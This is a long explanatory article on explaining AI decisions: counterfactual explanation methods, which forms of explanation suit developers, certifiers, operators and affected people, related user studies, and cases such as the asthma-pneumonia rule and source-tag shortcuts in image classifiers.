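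Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, particularly for criticisms, because a patient with an unusual case is probably easier to recognise. Developers could show invented cases instead, but Poché and colleagues warn that methods for generating complex data such as images do not reliably produce plausible examples. An invented engine would also have no inspection report. The privacy risk is smallest when the explanation goes to a developer who already has lawful access to the training data, and greatest when it goes to an affected person, who usually has no right to see anyone else's record.

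## How do counterfactual explanations work?

A counterfactual explanation shows a pilot how different the readings would have had to be for the engine alarm not to sound. For example, the alarm would not have sounded if vibration had been just under 0.6 and the other readings had stayed the same. The pilot could not tell this from the alarm's attributions (4, 3 and 0) and a list of similar past alarms, even with both.

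Researchers like counterfactual explanations partly because they resemble the way people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

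People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why something happened. A pilot who asks why the alarm sounded may want to know why it didn't stay silent, why it sounded for this engine and not the other, or why it sounded at 14:05 and not 14:00. A counterfactual explanation answers only the first question, because the other two require comparing two real sets of readings.

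Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes just want the unbroken chain of causes behind an event. Accident investigators often want that chain, which a counterfactual does not provide.

### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem. Unlike training, their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the x′ that minimises:

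λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- **x** is the actual input and **x′** is a candidate counterfactual.
- **f(x′)** is the model's output for the candidate and **y′** is the output that the person wanted. Squaring the difference penalises candidates that miss the target.
- **d(x, x′)** is the distance between the two inputs, which penalises large changes.
- **λ** sets how much missing the target matters compared with distance. The software raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

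For the engine alarm, the target score y′ could be 4.9, below the threshold of 5. If d is the sum of the changes and λ is 0.1, the best candidate lowers vibration to 0.78, which gives a score of 5.9, so the alarm still sounds. If λ is 10, the best candidate lowers vibration to 0.582, which gives a score of 4.91, so the alarm is silent.

The recipient of a counterfactual doesn't need to understand the model, and the model's owner doesn't need to publish it. Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed values. This is an advantage over attributions, which do not reliably predict the effect of changing an input. A counterfactual is also close to the explanation that the EU court suggested in case C-203/22.

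### What counts as a small change

The alarm has many counterfactuals. Three simple ones are:

| Change | V | T | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower vibration only | Just under 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lower temperature only | 1 | Just under 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower both equally | Just under 0.77 | Just under 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Lowering vibration alone is the smallest change by the sum, but lowering both is smaller by Euclidean distance. The sum favours putting the whole change into the most effective feature. Vibration has the larger gradient here (5 against 4), so any change in temperature is a waste. Euclidean distance squares each change, which makes one large change more expensive than two moderate ones. (The closest point of all by that measure is at about V = 0.74 and T = 0.80.)

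Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum because explanations that change few features are easier to understand. They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies. If this deviation were 0.1 for vibration and 0.2 for temperature, the scaled change would be 0.4/0.1 = 4 for lowering vibration alone and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for lowering temperature alone, so lowering temperature would be the better choice.

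The choice of distance measure can determine whether a counterfactual makes sense. Researchers tested this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, the search assigned fractional and negative values to race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4, although the real averages shown were all below 4. The answers became sensible when they divided the size of each feature's change by that feature's usual variation and added up the results. One answer was "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

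For two black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which proved that the network's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a model may still use a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. For example, none of the three counterfactuals for the engine alarm changes the oil pressure, yet the alarm uses it.

### Realistic and usable changes

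The nearest change may be impossible to make. Researchers have therefore added further conditions to the search.

**Sparsity** means changing few features. The weighted sum encourages it, and some methods also undo changes afterwards. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) describes DiCE, a method that resets slightly changed features to their original values for as long as the model's new decision holds.

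**Plausibility** means that the changed input should resemble real data. If vibration and temperature nearly always rise together, an engine with a vibration of 0.59 and a temperature of 1 may never have existed, so lowering both readings would be more plausible than lowering one. Plausibility matters even more for images. Wachter and colleagues point out that their method is essentially the one researchers use to fool image classifiers, where changes too small for people to notice can completely change the label. Such a change satisfies the formula but explains very little to a person.

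**Actionability** means that someone can make the change. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) observe in *Features of Explainability* that it is not very useful to advise a loan applicant to become younger. If the crew can cool the engine but cannot reduce its vibration, only the temperature change is usable, even though it is the largest of the three by either measure. If the crew could control only oil pressure, they would have no usable counterfactual, because a further drop would raise the score. DiCE lets users specify which features may change and within what limits.

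The distance between an input and its counterfactual is a poor guide to how much effort the change would take a person. DiCE, for example, counts any change of category as a distance of 1, so a new degree counts the same as a new job unless the user weights them differently.

**Causal constraints** account for how one change affects another. Mothilal and colleagues filter out suggestions such as gaining a degree while getting younger. In the engine example, suppose that each 0.1 drop in vibration also lowers the temperature by 0.05. The alarm would then stop with vibration at about 0.70 and temperature at 0.85, so the usual answer of 0.6 would overstate the change needed.

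Wachter and colleagues deliberately did not base their counterfactual explanations on a causal model. They argue that an accurate one is hard to build, and that a person checking their records for mistakes doesn't need one, because an error in one entry need not affect any other. This argument is good when someone is disputing a credit report but weak when a crew is deciding what to do to an engine.

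### Silencing the alarm without repairing the engine

A counterfactual describes what would change the model's output. If a worn bearing is making the engine shake and overheat, cooling the engine to 0.49 would silence the alarm but leave the bearing worn. Disconnecting the temperature sensor so that it reads 0 would also silence the alarm. Wachter and colleagues say more generally that counterfactuals describe what a system "believes", which need not match reality.

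A model can also learn a correlation that is useless as advice. Mothilal and colleagues explained a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one counterfactual was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Several others also included being married. The researchers attribute this to married people in the data having higher incomes, but that correlation is no reason to expect that getting married would raise someone's income.

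These answers are still useful to a developer because they reveal patterns the model perhaps should not use. An operator or affected person needs separate evidence that the suggested change would improve the actual situation.

### Choosing several answers

Many changes besides the three in the table would silence the alarm. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points, which can lead to different counterfactuals, and suggest giving people a varied selection. Someone who receives only one might be unable to act on it.

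DiCE searches for a whole set of k counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising:

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises candidates that do not produce the desired decision y. It drops to zero once the output is past the threshold by a fixed margin, so moving the output further brings no gain. The second term penalises distance from the original input. The third rewards variety among the counterfactuals, measured by det(K), the determinant of a table K of their pairwise similarities, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The determinant is 0 if any two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart.

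If distance is the sum of the changes, the alarm's vibration-only and temperature-only answers are 0.9 apart, which gives a determinant of about 0.72. The vibration-only answer and the one that lowers both are 0.4 apart, which gives a determinant of 0.49. DiCE would therefore favour the first pair if it gave variety enough weight. That pair lets a crew choose between two separate actions.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals changed the model's decision, even when it generated ten at a time. But they tended to be further from the original input than counterfactuals from methods that did not optimize for variety. Having several to choose from also lets a lender show an applicant only one, and the lender could pick one that does not mention race.

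### Ranges instead of points

The nearest counterfactual lies next to the boundary between two decisions, so a tiny error can reverse the new decision. With vibration and temperature both at 0.76 and no drop in oil pressure, the alarm scores 4.955 and does not sound. A drop in oil pressure of 0.05 would set it off again.

An interval counterfactual gives a lower and upper limit for each feature, and every combination within those limits produces the desired decision. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, give the example of a loan that an applicant would get with a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $54,200, rather than at exactly $50,000. Their method looks for the point x closest to the original input x̂ that meets a stricter condition:

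minimise d(x, x̂), subject to h(x + s) ≥ τ for every s in S

Here h is the model's output, τ is the threshold for the desired decision, and S contains every error s up to a chosen size ρ. The search alternates between finding the closest point that still gets the desired decision under every error considered so far and looking for another error that would change that decision. It stops when it finds no such error. Maragno and colleagues apply this method to decision trees, groups of trees and neural networks. The method varies only numerical features and leaves categories fixed.

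One interval counterfactual for the alarm puts vibration and temperature each between 0.65 and 0.75 and the drop in oil pressure at no more than 0.1. The worst combination in these ranges scores 4.975, so every combination keeps the alarm silent. The ranges give the crew some room for error but require larger changes to the readings than the nearest point does. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such ranges with users in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*.

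### When the model changes

A range protects against small errors in the readings but not against a new version of the model. If retraining replaced the alarm's formula with the earlier alternative, 4V + 3T + P, and kept the threshold, none of the three counterfactuals in the table would work. Vibration alone would have to fall below 0.5, temperature alone below 0.33, or both below about 0.71. The interval counterfactual would also fail, because its worst combination would score 5.35.

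Maragno and colleagues use a constructed example to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the weights of a simple linear model can invalidate the counterfactual for some inputs, however large the margin for errors in the input. The example does not show how often this happens in practice.

A developer can instead require a counterfactual to work for every plausible version of the model. For the two alarms, that means lowering vibration to just under 0.5 instead of 0.6. This is a larger reduction than the original model requires, and it helps only if the developer has correctly anticipated how the model might change. Loan applicants are especially vulnerable to model changes because they may spend a year following the advice before applying again.

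### The difficulty of finding the closest answer

Finding the closest counterfactual takes a little algebra for the engine alarm, but is computationally hard for many models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results. In the table, "hard" means no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

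| Model | Finding one closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Perceptron (a single weighted sum with a threshold) | Fast |
| Single decision tree | Fast |
| Monotonic model, in which raising an input can move the output in only one direction | Fast |
| ReLU network, a standard type of neural network | Hard |
| Combination of several perceptrons, ReLU networks or trees | Hard |
| k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by the most similar recorded cases | Hard for yes/no inputs; for continuous inputs, depends on the distance measure |

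Adding conditions can make an easy search for a counterfactual hard. For example, finding the closest counterfactual for a perceptron becomes hard if a neural network must also classify that counterfactual as plausible.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues studied Wachter and colleagues' combined penalty for models with yes/no inputs. They proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, no fast algorithm can guarantee a penalty within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest possible, unless P = NP.

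These results concern the worst cases, and the question remains largely open for continuous inputs such as engine readings. Artelt and colleagues note that existing search methods often find useful counterfactuals anyway. But those methods usually cannot guarantee the smallest change. A lender might advise an applicant to raise their income by £15,000 when £5,000 would have been enough, and neither would know. A regulator that insisted on the closest counterfactual would in effect restrict which models developers could use.

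### Five types of counterfactual

Nearly all existing methods produce only one type of counterfactual, but Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. They start from properties people might want in an explanation method, such as always giving an answer, and work out which are compatible.

Counterfactual explanations can give necessary or sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is something about the present case without which the decision would have been different. A sufficient reason is something that would have changed the decision if it had been present. Either kind can be local or global, and a global reason covers every case with a given decision. A local sufficient reason is "sceptical" if it would change the decision whatever the other features are, and "credulous" if it would do so with the other features as they were.

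Their definitions require each feature to have a limited number of values, so the examples below treat ranges of readings as values.

| Type | Example for the engine alarm |
|---|---|
| Global necessary | The alarm never sounds unless vibration is at least 0.4. |
| Local necessary | This alarm sounded only because vibration was at least 0.6. Any lower reading would have silenced it. |
| Global sufficient | The alarm never sounds if vibration is below 0.6 and oil pressure has not dropped. |
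| Local sceptical sufficient | Vibration below 0.4 would have silenced this alarm, whatever the other readings. |
| Local credulous sufficient | Vibration between 0.4 and 0.6 would have silenced this alarm, with the other readings as they were. |

The global sufficient example includes the condition that oil pressure has not dropped, which is already true of the present engine, while the local sufficient types mention only new values. The credulous example would fail if temperature stayed at 1 and oil pressure dropped fully, because even a vibration of 0.4 would then give a score of 5.

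Almost every existing method, including those of Wachter and Mothilal and their colleagues, gives credulous reasons. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this is partly unavoidable, because no method can always give an answer, mention only new values, and guarantee that those values work whatever the other features are. Necessary reasons don't always exist either. In their example, a program sends a friend to the beach if it is hot, to the mountains if it is mild and she likes climbing or if it is freezing and she likes skiing, and to the cinema otherwise. If it is freezing and she likes reading, she goes to the cinema, but neither fact is necessary because she would still go if it were mild, or if she liked climbing instead.

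Credulous reasons suit a person affected by a decision who wants to know what would have changed it, whereas certifiers need global reasons. For example, one global sufficient reason for the engine alarm is that it never sounds when the temperature reading is below 0.25. A certifier would see from this that a broken sensor is dangerous.

Global reasons are also much harder to verify. Anyone can check a credulous reason by running the model once, but a global reason has to hold for every possible input. Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking one is computationally hard in general, even with full access to the model's formula. The engine alarm is an exception because its weights are all positive, so a certifier only has to check the highest readings that the reason allows.

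## Which form of explanation suits which person and purpose?

Attributions, similar past cases and counterfactuals can each help explain the engine alarm, but nobody needs all three. Which one is useful depends mostly on how much time a person has and what they can do next.

| Audience | Question | Time available | Suitable form | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and what should I change? | Days or weeks | Attributions to look for shortcuts, and influential training cases to find bad records | Reading an attribution of 0 as proof that the model ignores a feature |
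| Certifier | Do I have good enough grounds to approve this? | Months | Counterfactual reasons that hold for every input, where anyone can verify them | Treating explanations of single outputs as a guarantee |
| Operator | Should I act on this output? | Seconds to hours | Training beforehand, then a short display of the main factors, with past cases if time allows | Getting the explanation too late, or treating a silent alarm as a repaired engine |
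| Investigator | Why did the system do that, and could it happen again? | Weeks or months | Reruns with changed inputs, and retraining without suspect records | Accepting a plausible account that does not match the model |
| Affected person | Why did I get this result, and can I challenge or change it? | Days to months | Several different counterfactuals, with a list of the main factors | Following advice that is impractical or out of date |

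Much of the matching of explanations to people and purposes is based on reasoning about what each form can show. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles on user studies and knew of no earlier review that had systematically mapped how designers adapt explanations to different audiences.

### One alarm, five audiences

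A developer might start with the attributions of 4 for vibration, 3 for temperature and 0 for oil pressure. Software can compute such attributions for thousands of alarms, and an odd result would show where to look for a shortcut. The 0 for oil pressure does not prove that the alarm ignores it. The past cases are useful too, because the developer might search the records for more false alarms like the one from engine B, where mechanics found a faulty sensor.

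These explanations would be of little use to a certifier, because each describes a single alarm. A statement about every input would be more useful, such as "the alarm never sounds when the temperature reading is below 0.25." For a large network, such a statement may be too hard to verify, in which case the certifier would have to rely on other evidence.

The explanation a pilot needs depends on the phase of flight. During take-off, the pilot may have time only for a trained response. In cruise, a short message that vibration and temperature are both at the top of their scales would show the pilot which separate gauges to check. The counterfactual explanation is riskier, because a pilot might silence the alarm by cooling the engine and leave the fault in place.

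EASA also counts maintenance engineers among the people who need operational explanations. A mechanic may have hours to deal with the same alarm. The three past engines are then probably the most useful explanation, because they suggest what to inspect.

Suppose an investigator later suspects that the temperature sensor caused a false alarm. With vibration at 1 and no drop in oil pressure, the alarm stays silent only if the temperature is below 0.5. If other evidence puts the true temperature at 0.6, the alarm would have sounded anyway, so the temperature sensor alone could not have caused it. A counterfactual works well here because the investigator is asking about the alarm's behaviour, not how to repair the engine.

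A passenger whose flight turns back because of the alarm gains almost nothing from knowing that the alarm would not have gone off if vibration had been below 0.6. The passenger cannot change the engine and probably wants to know whether it was really faulty. Counterfactuals suit affected people better when the inputs describe their own circumstances. A loan applicant, for example, might be able to correct a wrong income figure or save a larger deposit.

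### What EASA expects operators to receive

EASA's 2024 concept paper has eight objectives for the content and timing of explanations that operators receive:

- **EXP-10:** Work out what explanation each output needs, if the output matters to an operator's task.
- **EXP-11:** Present explanations clearly and unambiguously.
- **EXP-12:** Make them relevant, so that the operator can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate.
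- **EXP-13:** Choose a level of detail that suits the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and their general trust in the system.
- **EXP-14:** Let operators adjust the level of detail, if the system can be customised.
- **EXP-15:** Decide when explanations will be available, considering urgency, the operator's needs and the effect on the operation.
- **EXP-16:** Let operators ask for an explanation or for more detail.
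- **EXP-17:** Ensure that the explanations are valid.

To make an explanation relevant, EASA suggests six kinds of content: the system's goal, the assumptions and context behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the parts of the situation it took into account, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. Attributions can help explain the reasoning and the parts of the situation considered. But none of the three forms would show that a route-planning system had accepted a longer flight to save fuel, or that it was using a different weather source from the pilot.

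The right level of detail is a compromise, because a long explanation takes effort to absorb and a very short one may confuse the operator. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experts, and people with little trust in a system to want more than those who already trust it. Adjusting detail to trust could be dangerous, though, because operators who trust a faulty system too much would then see the least information about it. EASA accepts that some explanations, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning, should not increase trust.

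The timing of an explanation depends on what the system is about to do. If the system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft performs. Advance notice can also avoid startling the crew. Other explanations can come during or after an action, or when the operator asks.

EASA says that an operator in a time-critical situation does not need a real-time explanation and would not benefit from one. This seems to conflict with its guidance on detail, where it says that operators need concise explanations when time is short. Perhaps EASA means that a few words can help someone who has a minute but not someone who has three seconds. A manufacturer would have to find out, for each task, how much time an operator needs for a short explanation to help.

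For situations where operators have the least time, EASA proposes "latent explainability", the knowledge of a system that operators gain in training and later use to interpret its behaviour themselves. A pilot could learn in a simulator that a failed temperature sensor silences the engine alarm, and then wouldn't need a message about it in flight. This works only if the training is accurate, and retraining the model could make the pilot's knowledge out of date.

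EASA suggests ways to meet EXP-11 to EXP-16 but not EXP-17, even though EXP-17 covers validity, the attribute closest to faithfulness. A manufacturer could therefore test in detail how quickly pilots read a chart but have no agreed way to show that the chart is accurate.

### Studies with working operators

Air traffic controllers have tried out several kinds of explanation. In Project Bluebird, researchers and the British air traffic service NATS are building software agents that propose instructions to aircraft. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents manage a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans only its next instruction, while the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of all the aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display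 marked the other aircraft that constrained the agent's choice. For Falcon, it also drew the complete plans.

Marking the relevant aircraft is similar to a feature-based explanation, and it helped the controllers diagnose a mistake. Hawk had treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one might catch up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". Even with the display, the controllers could not understand why Hawk kept steering another aircraft when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation.

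Falcon's plans gave the controllers more to assess, but the controllers found them "a lot to interpret". A plan shows what the system intends to do, which controllers can compare with what they would do themselves, but it is not one of the three forms of explanation. Seeing an agent's reasoning did not make the controllers trust it, and their opinion of it fell as they watched it repeatedly fail to plan early enough. Procter and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary. The study had no comparison group without the displays, so it cannot show whether the displays would improve controllers' decisions.

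*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a more detailed tool, a timeline that instructors and controllers can replay after an exercise. It shows each conflict between aircraft, the strategy the agent chose and how the plans changed. The designers intend it for training and review because they think so much detail would be an unnecessary burden in routine work. They did not test this experimentally, but it fits EASA's idea of giving operators knowledge in advance.

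*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes a more controlled comparison, which the MAHALO project ran with 35 working controllers in two EU countries. The researchers varied whether the software's solutions followed the controller's own style, the group's average style or a calculated optimum, and whether it showed a basic drawing, a richer diagram, or the diagram with text. Controllers responded more positively to solutions that matched their preferred separation between aircraft. The type of display made no overall difference, although its effect depended partly on how well the solution matched the controller's style. For experienced operators, whether advice fits their way of working may matter more than how the system explains it.

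There is less evidence from power grids because AI decision support is still new to their control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one of the first such tools in use, GridOptions, which gives operators several plans for relieving congestion on the network. The operators keep full control. Comparing the plans may help them choose one, but it does not explain how the software found the plans.

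Medicine has more studies, with mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured how explanations affected the performance of clinicians using AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. The review's definition of an explanation covers almost anything meant to clarify the AI's advice, so these totals do not show which form works best.

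### Rules or examples

Experiments that compare forms directly have mostly used members of the public. *Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) describes two such experiments, each with 45 people. Participants imagined they had type 1 diabetes and chose whether to take more or less insulin than usual, with advice from a fictional system. One group saw rules, another examples, and a third no explanation.

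The rules showed where the advice would change. For instance, the system might recommend a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and add that it would have recommended a normal dose above 30. Such a rule is in effect a counterfactual that covers a range of values. The example group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been right.

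In the first experiment, participants practised on 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and said which of three factors had decided it. People who had seen rules correctly identified the factor more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation, although those with no explanation were already right nearly 70% of the time. Examples made no significant difference. Neither form of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

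The rules also made people feel they understood the system better, but how well people thought they understood it was almost unrelated to how well they predicted its advice (a correlation of −0.007). A manufacturer therefore cannot tell whether pilots understand an alarm just by asking them.

In the second experiment, the system was wrong in a third of cases, and participants had to choose the correct dose themselves. Neither form significantly increased the number of correct choices, though both made people follow the advice more often. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Several participants said that the explanations gave no causal reason, and most of those who had seen explanations in the first experiment found them hard to apply to new situations.

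The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and based them on the system's real rules. People would probably find it even harder to learn from incomplete or unfaithful explanations.

### Reapplying after a refusal

Someone who has been refused something may care less about predicting the model than about getting a different answer next time. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports a test of this in which people recruited online played career advisers to students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. The adviser could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added a star.

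The advisers had to get the student accepted on reapplying, and as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent. The model that judged applications had no information about the course timetable. In some tasks the timetable suited the explanation's advice, but in others the two conflicted, so following the advice took three semesters when another plan would have taken two.

In each of three experiments, the researchers compared one kind of explanation with "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. Every participant used both. In the table, the result for reason codes comes second in each pair.

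| Explanation | Participants | Applications accepted | Average semesters when the timetable conflicted | Preferred it to reason codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% against 77.2% | 2.90 against 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 100 | 81.0% against 79.2% | 2.62 against 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% against 72.3% | 2.95 against 2.36 | 75% |

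All three differences in semesters were statistically significant, but only two counterfactuals significantly raised the acceptance rate. Most people followed a counterfactual's suggested courses closely, even if that meant a long wait. With reason codes, they more often adapted the plan to the timetable. The bar chart showed how much more important one skill was than another, and this seems to have drawn people towards the top skill even when its courses came late.

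Counterfactuals worked well when they happened to fit the student's circumstances. When the timetable suited the advice, a single counterfactual led to slightly faster plans than reason codes, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08. The third experiment added a timetable that suited only one of the two counterfactuals. Most people picked the quicker one, and the average was 2.13 semesters, against 2.34 with reason codes. This supports offering several different counterfactuals, as DiCE does, although two that both conflict with someone's circumstances are little better than one.

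The averages cover only applications that succeeded. In the third experiment, reason codes led to more refusals on every timetable than two counterfactuals did. An applicant who used reason codes might therefore finish sooner but run a greater risk of another refusal. Which is better depends on how much a failed attempt would harm the applicant. It may be sensible for many applicants to have both kinds of explanation, though Upadhyay and colleagues did not test that combination.

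In every experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the other explanation to reason codes, even when it led to slower plans. Asking people which form they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

### Ranges, single points and feature scores

Röber and colleagues recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model. They gave each person SHAP scores, a single counterfactual, an interval counterfactual or no explanation. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model's estimate to be 50,000 lower.

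For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and any explanation before giving their own estimate. Only the group with interval counterfactuals got significantly closer to the true price than the group with no explanation. The improvements with single counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and SHAP scores (p = 0.163) were not statistically significant. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranges work better than single points, although the paper's abstract calls ranges clearly superior.

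For the next 20 houses, participants guessed the model's prediction, and no kind of explanation significantly improved their guesses. For the last 30, they could either estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. The interval group chose the model more often than the group with no explanation, which does not necessarily mean they understood it. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

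Stronger evidence for ranges comes from VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They showed 252 people loan applications that had been refused, with either a single counterfactual or a range, and asked twelve questions about what an applicant could do. People who saw ranges answered more questions correctly, felt that they understood better and were more confident. The format of the explanation (numbers, sentences or pictures) affected how quickly people answered, but not how well they understood.

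Ranges may help partly because they leave people less to work out. People can see at once whether an income falls within a range, but with a single counterfactual they have to guess which other incomes would lead to the same decision. This is useful to a loan applicant, even one who has learned little about how the model treats other people.

### From lay participants to trained operators

The evidence applies best to affected persons because most of them, like the participants in these experiments, are members of the public. But the participants were pretending to be affected. None of them had to follow the advice for a year before applying again, or support children while taking on the extra work that a counterfactual recommended.

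Explanations could be more or less useful to trained operators than to these participants. Operators' knowledge of the subject may help. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature-based explanations helped people understand a model that predicted reoffending, a familiar subject, but not one that predicted forest cover. Similarly, a pilot who knows what engine vibration feels like may get more from a short list of factors than a member of the public would.

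Professionals may also have less use for an explanation because they have their own way of deciding. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a study of judges who used counterfactuals when assessing defendants before trial. The judges misinterpreted the counterfactuals at first, and eventually ignored them and relied on their own expertise. A counterfactual that helps a loan applicant therefore may not help an operator.

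The controllers' comments give some support for showing operators a short display of the main factors, but the preference for training over explanations in an emergency is based mainly on EASA's judgement. Lay participants did not learn to predict either the insulin system or the house-price model from explanations of single outputs. This suggests that pilots would not learn how an alarm generally behaves from its messages in flight, though pilots have far more practice than someone who sees 20 houses. A manufacturer could test this in a simulator by comparing pilots who were taught the alarm's weaknesses beforehand with pilots who saw only its messages.

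None of these experiments tested developers, certifiers or investigators, so their rows are based on what each form can logically establish. For investigations and legal compliance, Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution with techniques that cannot readily provide the true reason for a decision. They also suggest that presentation may matter less to these users, who have a strong interest in understanding the system and can make the effort. Investigators and certifiers can therefore use explanations that would be far too difficult for a pilot, if the explanations are faithful.

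## Do explanations expose faults before a system is deployed?

Developers have found serious faults by examining explanations of models that did well in tests. But papers don't report faults that everyone missed, so published successes can't show how often explanations fail to expose a fault. To find out, researchers have planted faults in models. In two such experiments, people who looked at explanations did not clearly reject models with a hidden shortcut unless they knew what to look for.

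### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate method produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

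The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have sent home patients who badly needed hospital care.

Nobody saw this rule in the neural networks, but the team reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature. They worried more about similar faults they could not see, for example that pregnancy might also appear to lower the risk. They therefore chose logistic regression, a readable weighted formula. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

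This choice reduced accuracy somewhat. On one dataset, the networks ranked a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. On another, the gap was only about two percentage points.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second dataset, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and a further term for each of ten pairs of features:

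risk score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original team had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably because these patients got earlier or more intensive care. The risk jumped at about age 86, but the researchers could not tell whether doctors treated the oldest patients differently or the model was wrong.

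Testing at other hospitals would probably not have exposed the asthma fault. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. Another hospital that gave asthma patients intensive care would have shown the same pattern, and the model would have scored well for predicting it. The fault would have shown up only if hospitals had started sending such patients home.

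This is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that testing cannot. However, it supports readable models more than post-hoc explanations, because nobody used a post-hoc method to find the fault in the networks. The readers also had to know enough medicine to find the rule suspicious.

### Source tags, rails and image borders

Post-hoc explanations have exposed faults in image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers that both did well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used a feature-based method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the model one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it:

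Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, so units that contributed more get a larger share. The pixels' final scores form a heatmap.

For a picture of a horse, a neural network classifier's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while an older type of classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the older model's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's classification changed from "car" to "horse".

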